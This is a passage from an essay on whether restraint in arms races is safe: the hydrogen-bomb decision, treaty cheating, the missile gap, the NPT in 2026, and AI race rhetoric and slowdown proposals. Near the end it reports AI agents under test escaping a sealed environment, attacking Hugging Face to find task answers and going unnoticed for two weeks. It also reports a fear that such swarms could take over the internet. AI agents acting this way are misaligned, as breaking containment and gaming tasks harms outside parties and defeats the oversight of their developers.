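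Truman asked only whether the Soviet Union could succeed, which is the second premise of the restriction argument. He did not ask how much a Soviet lead would harm a country with a large atomic arsenal, or whether an American Super would prevent that harm. Those were the points on which the General Advisory Committee had disagreed with Strauss.

### Boosted, layered and two-stage bombs

Whether the Soviet Union could have won depends on what each side tested, and people often confuse three designs.

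In a boosted bomb, a fission explosion ignites a small amount of fusion fuel at the core. The fusion releases fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium or plutonium. Nearly all the energy still comes from fission, so boosting makes an atomic bomb more efficient but doesn't change its scale.

In 1948 the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov proposed the Sloyka, or Layercake, a bomb with shells of fusion fuel and uranium around a fission core. It needs a lot of fissile material to burn a fairly small amount of fusion fuel, and designers could not scale it up to many megatons.

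A two-stage bomb keeps the fission bomb and the fusion fuel apart. Radiation from the fission explosion squeezes the fuel to a high density before it ignites, so the fuel burns far better. A small fission bomb can then set off as much fusion fuel as the designer wants. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam worked this out in March 1951, 14 months after Truman's decision. Until then, nobody in the United States knew how to make a Super that worked.

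| Date | Test | Type | Yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | Mike (United States) | Two-stage, but more than 50 tons in weight and no use as a weapon | 10 |
| November 1952 | King (United States) | Fission only | 0.5 |
| August 1953 | Joe-4 (Soviet Union) | Layered | 0.4 |
| March 1954 | Castle Bravo (United States) | Two-stage, suitable for aircraft | 15 |
| November 1955 | RDS-37 (Soviet Union) | Two-stage, suitable for aircraft | A few |

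Strauss later pointed out that the first Soviet thermonuclear test came less than a year after the American one, and argued that a country that had waited would have had no time to catch up. He was comparing the American test, Mike, with the Soviet test, Joe-4, which had a twenty-fifth of Mike's power and was less powerful than the American fission bomb King. The Soviet Union first tested a design like Mike's three years after Mike.

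### York's alternative worlds

Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, worked out what might have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He published the argument in "The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb" (*Scientific American*, 1975) and then in his book *The Advisors* (1976). York assumed that the United States would have given up the Super in January 1950 but continued work on boosting and larger fission bombs, and that the Soviets would have ignored its example.

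In both of York's alternative worlds, the Soviet Union tests Joe-4 in August 1953, American monitors detect that it is partly a fusion bomb, and the government responds with a crash programme. York based the programme's pace on the real one. Mike was tested 32 months after Truman ordered an all-out effort, so the same pace would put the American test in April 1956. York thought the Americans would probably have been quicker, perhaps testing as early as September 1955, because they would have had three more years of theoretical work, results from the 1951 boosting test, and electronic computers that were only coming into use when the real Mike was being planned.

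His two worlds differ only in the date of the first Soviet two-stage test. In the worst plausible world, it happens when it really did. In the most probable one, it happens in 1957 or 1958, because the Soviets would not have had Mike as evidence that a much better design existed, or any clues about how it worked that they may have found in its fallout.

| | What happened | Most probable alternative | Worst plausible alternative |
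|---|---|---|---|
| First American two-stage test | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet two-stage test | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |
| American lead | 3 years | About 1 to 3 years | Between 2 months ahead and 5 months behind |

York thought that a gap of a few months would not have mattered, because turning one successful test into a large number of weapons takes much longer, and the United States had more production capacity. It would also have had its fission stockpile throughout. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data, gives the 1955 totals as 3,057 American nuclear weapons and 200 Soviet ones. York concluded that the common belief that disaster would have followed was "almost surely wrong".

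He also described a better outcome, in which neither side had the bomb until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power and might have agreed to stop it. He put the chance of this at much less than even, but thought it worth a small risk.

### Sakharov's testimony

Sakharov was the leading inventor of the Soviet hydrogen bomb before he became a dissident and won the Nobel Peace Prize. Gorelik (2020), in *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, quotes his 1989 comments on Teller's position. Sakharov wrote that Stalin and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet nuclear project, already knew what the weapon could do and would never have given it up. They would have seen any American pause, temporary or permanent, either as a trick to avoid or as "a manifestation of stupidity or weakness" to exploit at once.

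Soviet documents released since 1995 support him on the first point. In April 1948 the spy Klaus Fuchs supplied a detailed report on American ideas for the Super. That June the Soviet government recruited Sakharov's group to help with the calculations. By the autumn, more than a year before Truman's decision, Soviet physicists were working on two designs. The General Advisory Committee's majority had hoped that an American example would have some effect, but it almost certainly would not have swayed Stalin.

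Sakharov's testimony weakens York's argument much less, because York had already assumed that the Soviets would carry on regardless. To refute him, Sakharov would have had to show that they could have exploited a lead, and the dates make that difficult. Stalin died in March 1953, before the Joe-4 test. In York's worst plausible case, Stalin's successors would have been five months ahead with a single tested device, facing an arsenal fifteen times the size of their own. Sakharov was describing what Soviet leaders would have wanted to do. He was well placed to judge that, although he was writing forty years later and Beria had never let his group see the intelligence reports.

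### Where York's dates are weak

York's case for a Soviet delay depends on what the Soviets learned from Mike, which historians still dispute. Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1990 that the fallout may have revealed the essential secret, that the fusion fuel had burned under strong compression. They found that British scientists learned the same secret from debris of the 1955 Soviet test. According to Wellerstein, the Soviets later said that they had bungled their analysis of Mike's fallout. Gorelik thinks Sakharov came up with the two-stage design independently, and notes that Fuchs's 1948 report contained an early version of compression by radiation, which Soviet physicists had overlooked. If Gorelik is right, the Soviets might not have needed Mike, and York's worst plausible world is more likely than he thought.

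The American dates are uncertain too. Wellerstein asks whether Teller and Ulam would have had their idea without the crash programme. The idea came to them during the final calculations for a test called George, which the government had added in response to the Soviet atomic bomb. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote in 1952 that the discovery was "largely accidental". Teller answered that it was a fairly slight modification of ideas known in 1946.

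Teller's view supports York's estimate better than Bethe's does. If Teller was right that competent physicists were bound to find the design once they looked, an American programme starting in 1953 would soon have caught up. If Bethe was right that it took a stroke of genius, the Americans might have needed much longer, but so might the Soviets. They kept working on the original, unworkable Super until the end of 1953, whereas Ulam's calculations had shown the Americans its flaws in early 1950.

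If York was too optimistic and the Americans had needed the full five years that the General Advisory Committee allowed, their first two-stage test would have come in August 1958, nearly three years after the Soviet one. The fission arsenal would have had to deter Moscow during that gap and until the new bombs had been built in numbers. By the two-thirds rule, ten bombs like King would destroy about as much as one like Castle Bravo, so a large fission force could still have devastated the Soviet Union.

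American officials also feared Soviet pressure short of an attack. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's 1950 review of American strategy, warned that a Soviet lead in hydrogen bombs would bring greatly increased pressure on the free world. Some pressure is plausible, but the American monopoly on atomic bombs had won few concessions from Stalin, and the Soviets would have had a much smaller advantage.

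Bundy finds York's argument "persuasive technically, but not politically", because no president could have avoided terrible damage at home if he had renounced the weapon and the Soviets had then appeared to break through. Oppenheimer's case suggests how severe that damage could have been. The Atomic Energy Commission withdrew his security clearance in 1954, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was among the charges against him. Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the options his advisers gave him, but they gave him only two, a crash programme and unilateral renunciation.

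### A ban on the first test

Bundy's missing option, a version of what Fermi and Rabi had suggested, was for the United States to propose that neither country test a fusion weapon. Nobody could be sure that such a bomb worked without testing it, and the Americans had just detected a Soviet test from outside Soviet territory. A test ban would therefore have avoided the demand for foreign control and inspection that had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. Both sides could also have continued their theoretical work, which would have limited what either could lose if the other broke the agreement.

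According to Bundy, there is no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to develop the idea, and they did not press it. Fermi testified at Oppenheimer's clearance hearing that he had thought "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born" (quoted in Polenberg 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

Vannevar Bush, the wartime head of American military science, revived the proposal on 6 May 1952 at a State Department meeting with Oppenheimer and other disarmament advisers. He suggested telling the Soviets that the United States would not test a hydrogen bomb if they promised the same. The Americans would not need inspections to learn whether the Soviets kept their word. Bush offered this only as an illustration, according to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952). John Ferguson, a department official, doubted that it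 would be useful. American policy was that disarmament had to begin with disclosure and verification, and an agreement without them would suggest that they were not essential.

Bush took his case as far as Acheson, who would not try to stop a programme with so much technical and political momentum. Bethe also urged delay in a September 1952 letter to Dean, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Wellerstein published the letter on Restricted Data (2012). Nobody asked Truman to postpone the test for the sake of an agreement. The United States exploded Mike on 1 November 1952, and Stalin died four months later.

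If Sakharov was right about Stalin, he would probably have refused a test ban or taken it for a trick, and Bundy does not claim that he would have accepted one. A ban on all fusion tests would also have stopped the American boosting programme, which the General Advisory Committee wanted, and a ban that allowed boosted bombs would have needed a yield limit that both sides could check. But the United States would have lost little by offering a ban. If the Soviets had accepted and then cheated, their first full test would probably have revealed it. The Americans would then have been no worse off than in York's worst plausible case, and they would have done more of the theory. After Stalin died in March 1953, his successors could also have considered the offer before either country had shown that the weapon worked.

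### Why the United States could afford to wait

In 1950, the Soviets had a high chance of getting the hydrogen bomb (*p* in the rule for deciding whether to build a weapon), since they were trying hard and did succeed. But the harm from their being first (*h*) was much lower than it would have been in 1940, because the United States already had an arsenal it could use to retaliate.

The ability to detect nuclear tests made waiting less risky. Unlike the Allies in 1942, the Americans of 1949 could expect to learn of a rival's first fusion test and have years to respond before the rival built a large stockpile. But they could not detect the research that came before a test, and they did not know how early Sakharov and his colleagues had started. A country relying on detection would have needed its own physicists to keep studying fusion weapons.

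Few people in the debate could properly weigh the argument about the atomic arsenal, because the government kept the size of the stockpile secret even from senior officials. George Kennan, who headed the State Department's planning staff and opposed the hydrogen bomb, never knew how many atomic bombs the United States had and never asked.

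## Have rivals gained by breaking agreements, and how often was a feared race real?

The dispute over the hydrogen bomb depended on guesses about work that Moscow kept secret. A government can wrongly trust a rival that is cheating, which is the danger people cite when they argue against restriction, or it can race against a rival that is hardly trying, as the Allies did with Germany. American governments made both mistakes during the Cold War. They also underestimated a real competitor, the Soviet Union, which tested an atomic bomb in 1949, years earlier than they expected.

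| Case | The fear or the agreement | What the rival was doing | What the rival gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 | The CIA thought 1953 most likely | Testing one in August 1949 | An end to the American monopoly |
| Bomber gap, mid-1950s | Hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers | Building a few dozen | Nothing |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Hundreds of Soviet long-range missiles by about 1960 | Deploying about four by 1961 | A few years of undeserved prestige |
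| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | No nuclear tests by either side | Preparing a large series, which began in September 1961 | Test data and a lead of some months |
| Biological Weapons Convention, from 1972 | No biological weapons | Running the largest such programme in history | Weapons that could not reach most of the United States |
| Iraq, to 1991 | No nuclear weapons, under inspection | Enriching uranium in secret | No bomb |
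| North Korea, 1985–2003 | No nuclear weapons, under inspection | Making undeclared plutonium, then working on enrichment | A bomb, tested in 2006 |

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up offensive biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, a step that opponents of restriction say a country must never take. The United States then destroyed its stocks. Britain, which had already ended its own programme, proposed a treaty, but the Soviet Union opposed it until 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

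The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention from the start. The arms-control scholar Leitenberg (2014) told the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing. The programme grew to 40 to 50 institutes and factories, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight of the plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year if the leadership expected a major war.

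The British draft of the treaty had included on-site inspection and a ban on research, but the American and Soviet negotiators removed both. Without a right of inspection, the treaty was more like two separate promises of self-restraint, and only one of the two governments kept its promise.

By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents and ways of delivering them. But after almost twenty years of genetic engineering, the stockpile still consisted of traditional strains. Aircraft would have delivered them with sprays and small bombs, and could reach Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the 2012 book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, Soviet engineers never completed a system for long-range missiles either. Leitenberg infers that the targets would have been in Europe or China, so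 NATO troops in Germany were less safe than the treaty implied. The programme's known victims were Soviet citizens, at least 66 of whom died in 1979 after anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk.

Nixon's decision therefore did the United States no identifiable harm, partly because no war broke out in Europe and partly because the country kept thousands of nuclear weapons, which it could have used to retaliate against a biological attack. A country without another way to retaliate would have taken a much bigger risk by disarming alone.

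The programme stayed secret until the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow to close it as many as fifteen times in little over a year, and Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive show that his foreign and defence ministers discussed the concealment, and that he received a memo on biological weapons in May 1990. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. When Leitenberg testified, three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

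### Did Moscow think the Americans were cheating too?

From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to suggest that the United States was secretly carrying on. The White House and the CIA found out in early 1971 and stopped the messages by the middle of that year.

Leitenberg has given two accounts of the operation's effect. In the 2012 book, he and Zilinskas called it a horrendous mistake that may have reinforced the Soviets' existing belief that the Americans were cheating. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports their view that, at the least, the Soviets seem to have made more anthrax because of it. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the false messages had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty.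 He had interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, and had found no mention of the messages in the Central Committee papers he had seen.

The two accounts can both be right, since a false belief could have raised anthrax production without causing the decision to cheat. The absence of that belief from the papers is weak evidence, because they date from 1986 to 1992 and the decision came in 1971. The programme's age is better evidence, since it began in 1928, when no likely enemy had anything similar. Soviet biologists also saw military money as a way to rebuild genetics, which Stalin's government had crushed, much as Paul Harteck had looked to the German army for research funds. And Soviet intelligence did not find an American programme in two decades, yet the Soviet one did not shrink. If the leaders did believe in American cheating, their belief, like General Groves's fear of a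 German bomb, persisted despite a lack of evidence.

### The test moratorium

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. Each government announced that it would hold back, without a treaty or inspectors. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had made no promise, tested four bombs between February 1960 and April 1961.

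On 10 July 1961 Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that the Soviet Union would test again that autumn. Andrei Sakharov passed him a note arguing against it, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others. The tests began on 1 September, and over about two months the Soviets set off more than fifty bombs, including a 50-megaton one on 30 October that was too heavy to be a practical weapon.

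The United States resumed underground testing within two weeks, but did not test in the atmosphere again until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviets. That delay is the best evidence for the restriction argument in this case. The Soviets had prepared in secret while the American test organisation ran down. Kennedy told Americans in March 1962 that the Soviet tests had brought substantial gains but not superiority, and that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

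The Soviet lead did not last, because the United States carried out nearly a hundred tests in 1962 alone. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could expect to detect the others' explosions from outside their territory. They left out underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes. The proposal that McGeorge Bundy thought Truman should have made in 1950 would have relied on the same kind of detection.

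### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted inspections, but inspectors checked only what it declared. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein's government greatly enlarged a secret effort to enrich uranium. Its engineers chose the electromagnetic method that Oak Ridge had used during the Second World War. The Americans had long since published the details because they thought nobody would want such a wasteful process again. Inspectors regularly visited the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha while some of this work went on in other buildings there.

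The war over Kuwait in 1991 exposed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. By then Iraq had produced little more than a kilogram of uranium, most of it only slightly enriched. By common estimates it was still one to three years from a bomb, and Saddam might have kept Kuwait if he had waited that long before invading. The cheating brought him no weapon, and UN inspectors dismantled what was left of the programme. The IAEA later drew up stronger inspection rules, which let inspectors visit undeclared sites in countries that accept them.

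In 2002 the American and British governments made the opposite mistake about Iraq. They said that Saddam was rebuilding his nuclear programme, and they invaded the following March. The American team that searched the country afterwards found that the programme had ended in 1991.

North Korea is the one clear case of a Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty member that cheated and got the bomb. It joined in 1985 but put off inspections until 1992, when inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it admitted. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed after American officials accused it in 2002 of a secret uranium enrichment effort. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

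The agreements slowed North Korea's plutonium production even though it cheated. Its reactor at Yongbyon produces roughly 20 megawatts of heat. At three-quarters of a gram of plutonium per megawatt per day, it makes 15 grams a day, enough for one Nagasaki bomb in 14 months. An eight-year freeze held back the material for about seven bombs, and North Korea never finished two much larger reactors. But the freeze did not limit uranium work, and the treaty had helped North Korea by letting it collect the parts of a plutonium programme as a member in good standing.

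With around 50 warheads, the North Korean government has probably made itself safe from invasion, but it has not conquered South Korea or forced major concessions from it. South Korea held back, giving up a secret nuclear programme in the 1970s under American pressure, and has relied on American protection since. The United States had thousands of warheads the whole time, so American restraint did not give North Korea the opportunity to build its own.

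### The Soviet bomb that came early

On 20 September 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviets had tested one three weeks before. General Groves had spoken of up to twenty years, partly because he thought they lacked good uranium ore. The Franck report, written by scientists in Chicago, had correctly estimated three or four years.

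This is a serious point in favor of those who distrust restrictions, because a government that holds back in the belief that its rival is ten years behind may be relying on a bad estimate. However, the United States was not holding back in the 1940s, so its mistake was only one of intelligence.

Having the bomb early may have made Stalin bolder. In the spring of 1950 he allowed North Korea to invade the South, and a Soviet record of the talks lists the Soviet bomb as one reason the Americans were unlikely to intervene. They did intervene, and the war ended with the front line close to where it had begun.

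### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the mid-1950s American intelligence made the opposite mistake and overestimated the Soviet bomber force. At an air show in 1955 the Soviets flew some of their new M-4 bombers past foreign guests more than once, and the guests counted them as different aircraft. American estimates between 1954 and 1957 ran into the hundreds. The Soviet Union had about 30 M-4s in 1956 and built only 93 in all. Congress voted the Air Force more than $900 million extra in 1956, and the American bomber fleet grew to over 2,500, though most were medium bombers that needed foreign bases or refuelling. Photographs from U-2 spy planes, which began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956, helped correct the estimates.

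Fear of a missile gap followed almost at once. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. In November the Gaither Report, a study for Eisenhower, warned of a dangerous Soviet lead. Air Force and CIA estimates in 1958 allowed for several hundred Soviet missiles as early as 1959 and thousands in the 1960s. The fear was that several hundred missiles could destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to strike back.

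Khrushchev encouraged this by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The Soviet Union had only four ICBMs in 1961, all at one unprotected site at Plesetsk, while the United States had about forty. The Soviets had chosen not to build many of their clumsy first model. In June 1961, American analysts still estimated that the Soviet force had 50 to 100 launchers. In September, using new satellite photographs, they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25.

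The Kennedy administration knew by the end of 1961 that it was far ahead of the Soviet Union, but it still built 1,054 ICBMs. The Soviet Union began a large build-up a few years later and overtook the American total around 1970, so the race that Americans had imagined in 1958 did eventually take place.

### Belfield's warning

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, used the Manhattan Project and the missile gap to warn people working on AI. He writes that in each case some of the cleverest and best-intentioned people of their generation believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy when the enemy was not racing. He focuses on Leo Szilard and Daniel Ellsberg.

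In the late 1950s, Ellsberg joined the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, and worked seventy-hour weeks on how to deter a surprise missile attack. He turned down a generous pension plan because he did not expect to live to collect it. After learning the real number of Soviet missiles, he concluded that he and his colleagues had been working on the wrong problem and had made the world less safe.

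Belfield argues that both efforts mainly brought dangerous weapons forward, the atomic bomb by perhaps a decade and large missile forces by about five years. He also blames secrecy for prolonging the myth, because the government restricted the 1961 missile estimates to people with clearances above "top secret". He urges experts to be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they support a sprint of their own.

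His central factual claim, that neither Germany nor the Soviet Union was making the effort Americans feared, is correct. His account of causes is less convincing. The United States first tested an ICBM, unsuccessfully, in June 1957, before either the Soviet missile test or the Gaither Report. The missile gap can explain why the Americans built so many missiles so quickly, but not why they built them at all. Similarly, the letter Szilard drafted for Einstein led only to a small research grant, and the decision to build a bomb came more than two years later.

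Belfield also treats the 50-megaton test of 30 October 1961 as an answer to an American speech nine days earlier that exposed the missile gap. But Khrushchev had announced the test on 17 October, four days before the speech, and Sakharov's group had been designing the bomb since the summer. The Soviet biological weapons programme also does not fit easily among the races Belfield considers mistaken, because it was already decades old when American disinformation began.

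The advice to be highly confident before sprinting is the hardest part to accept. Belfield grants that the scientists of 1939 to 1942 were arguably right to act on what they knew. They were far from highly confident, and requiring high confidence would have ruled out the Manhattan Project when it was reasonable to fear a German bomb. The evidence instead supports a rule that a government should keep checking whether its rival is racing and be willing to stop if it is not. By the end of 1944 the Americans knew that Germany was not racing to build a bomb, and in 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union was not racing to build missiles, but they kept building both times.

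American officials feared that a rival was ahead or about to be ahead in four of the contests covered so far: the German bomb, Soviet bombers, Soviet missiles and the hydrogen bomb. Only in the hydrogen bomb was the rival making a comparable effort at the time. Four famous cases are too few to give a rate, and historians remember false alarms partly because they are embarrassing. But the cases do show that a government's belief in a race is poor evidence that one exists. A government can also be wrong to believe it has a comfortable lead, as the United States was before the Soviet atomic test of 1949.

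### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty has achieved

In March 1963 Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed states. There were four at the time, and there are nine now: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, along with India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Together they had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

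Many countries stopped on the way to a bomb or gave one up:

- South Africa dismantled six finished bombs.
- Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan returned the Soviet warheads left on their territory.
- Sweden, Switzerland, Taiwan, South Korea, Brazil, Argentina and Libya all ended programmes or serious preparations.

How much credit the treaty deserves is disputed. Kennedy wanted a test ban, and his figure was a warning rather than a careful forecast, so the gap between 25 and nine exaggerates what any policy achieved. Sweden turned away from the bomb before the treaty took effect, largely because of the cost and because it expected American help. Taiwan and South Korea stopped because the United States threatened to withdraw support. Brazil and Argentina ended their rivalry by inspecting each other, and joined the treaty only afterwards. South Africa also disarmed before joining.

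The effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is hard to measure because the countries readiest to sign were those with no interest in a bomb. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for this in a 2016 study and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, though no such adjustment can be complete. Inspections also strengthened American pressure by giving Washington evidence to act on, as in Taiwan in the 1970s. The treaty probably did most for countries that were leaning against a bomb and wanted to know that their neighbours were too.

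The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and the IAEA's board has found six in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran. Of these, only North Korea has built a bomb. Other members may have cheated without being caught, but if one had gained a decisive advantage that way, it would be hard to miss by now.

### Where the treaties stand in late 2026

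New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Both countries had met the limits by 2018. The pandemic stopped inspections in 2020, the war in Ukraine kept them from restarting, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, ending the limits on the two largest arsenals. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

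Nothing has replaced it. Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they gave no date and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China refuses to join three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, has since said that reviving the old agreements would hardly be useful and that Russia cannot ignore British and French weapons, according to Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США*.

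Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026 to review the treaty, and for the third review conference in a row they failed to agree on a final document. The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

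Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that NPT review conferences should not focus on regional disputes. That would avoid one kind of deadlock, but the conference's president said more than one section was in difficulty. Geo News reported that negotiators had already cut the direct call for a successor to New START and all mention of North Korea's programme.

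Iran is now the hardest test of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash* reports a US complaint that Iran has kept inspectors out of the sites bombed in 2025. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A memorandum signed on 18 June allowed 60 days to reach a final settlement, but the deadline passed in August without one. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reported that in September the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council said a decision on leaving the treaty would depend on Washington's behaviour.

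Members of Iran's parliament have registered ten proposals to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*. Vestnik Kavkaza's *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте* reports that the chairman of parliament's security committee says parliament could pass a law quickly once the leadership decides, and that the foreign ministry says it has not decided. On 5 December the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in Doha that Iran was still a member and was not considering withdrawal, but that membership had not protected its nuclear programme and Iranians were debating whether to change their nuclear doctrine. He also said that the late supreme leader's religious ban on nuclear weapons still applies, according to Infobae's *El canciller iraní reconoció que en su país “existe un debate* (2026).

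Araghchi's complaint is a new form of the restriction argument. North Korea left the treaty, built bombs and has not been invaded, while Iran stayed in and two nuclear-armed states bombed it. Other governments may well conclude that restraint does not benefit them.

But Iran is an imperfect example of restraint. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, far beyond what power stations need, and the IAEA's board had just found it in breach of its inspection agreement. It was close enough to a bomb to alarm its enemies but did not have one to deter them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also never promised to protect members from attack. Most members benefit from it because their neighbours have also given up the bomb.

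## Does the argument carry over to AI?

In the AI version of the argument, China takes Germany's place. Chris Wright, the US Energy Secretary, made the comparison on 28 February 2025 at Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. Biefeldt (2025), in *DOE Secretary Chris Wright visits ORNL*, quotes him telling reporters, "Imagine the world today if the Nazis developed atomic weapons before the United States." Wright called AI "Manhattan Project two" and said the United States had to win this race too. In New Mexico earlier that week, he described a Nazi bomb as "a threat too great to fathom", according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Emphasizes Importance of AI Leadership, Nuclear Modernization*.

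Few people state the counterfactual even this plainly. Wright did not say that restrictions would have given Hitler the bomb, so his listeners had to infer that. He also said that Germany and the United States began a race as the war started, although Germany never made the industrial effort a bomb required.

Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, made a similar appeal to the history of the bomb in "Our Oppenheimer Moment", a *New York Times* essay. He was responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in developing more advanced AI. Karp (2023) wrote that America's adversaries "will not pause" to debate the merits of military technology, and he ended with Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. He did not mention Germany, and he wrote that the letter urged Roosevelt to explore building a nuclear weapon, which Einstein had not asked for. Karp acknowledged that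 Palantir, which sells software to the American military, has a stake in the debate.

Erik Torenberg of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz borrowed Karp's theme for a different purpose. In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (2026), he imagines that a private company built the atomic bomb and then told Truman he could not use it on cities. He was criticizing Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had refused to give the American military unlimited use of them. Torenberg treats the building of such weapons as settled and asks only who should control them, so despite its title, his essay is not a version of the restriction argument.

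President Trump makes the argument about AI without citing the nuclear history. When a reporter asked him on 13 September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile commentary. The next day he said that only China was celebrating the opposition to AI, and Vice President JD Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse. Leavy's *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) sided with Trump.

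### What the proposed limits would do

The slowdown plan came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it. The second is an incident in July, when more than a thousand AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a sealed environment got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to find answers to their task. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders). Amodei fears that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

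He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic has committed itself to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

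Under Amodei's plan, training would continue throughout. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China, stop smuggling and prevent Chinese companies from copying American models. The plan therefore combines self-restraint with denying China technology and, eventually, mutual agreement.

He accepts a large part of the restriction argument. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed more. He also thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. Most estimates of the lead are well under a year, so by his reasoning the democracies could not gain that much time unless they widened the lead or China slowed down too.

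Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. They announced their bill on 3 September, before its full text was out (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026), and unveiled it later that month. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules. It defines superintelligence to include systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so the ban could reach models much closer to today's than the word suggests.

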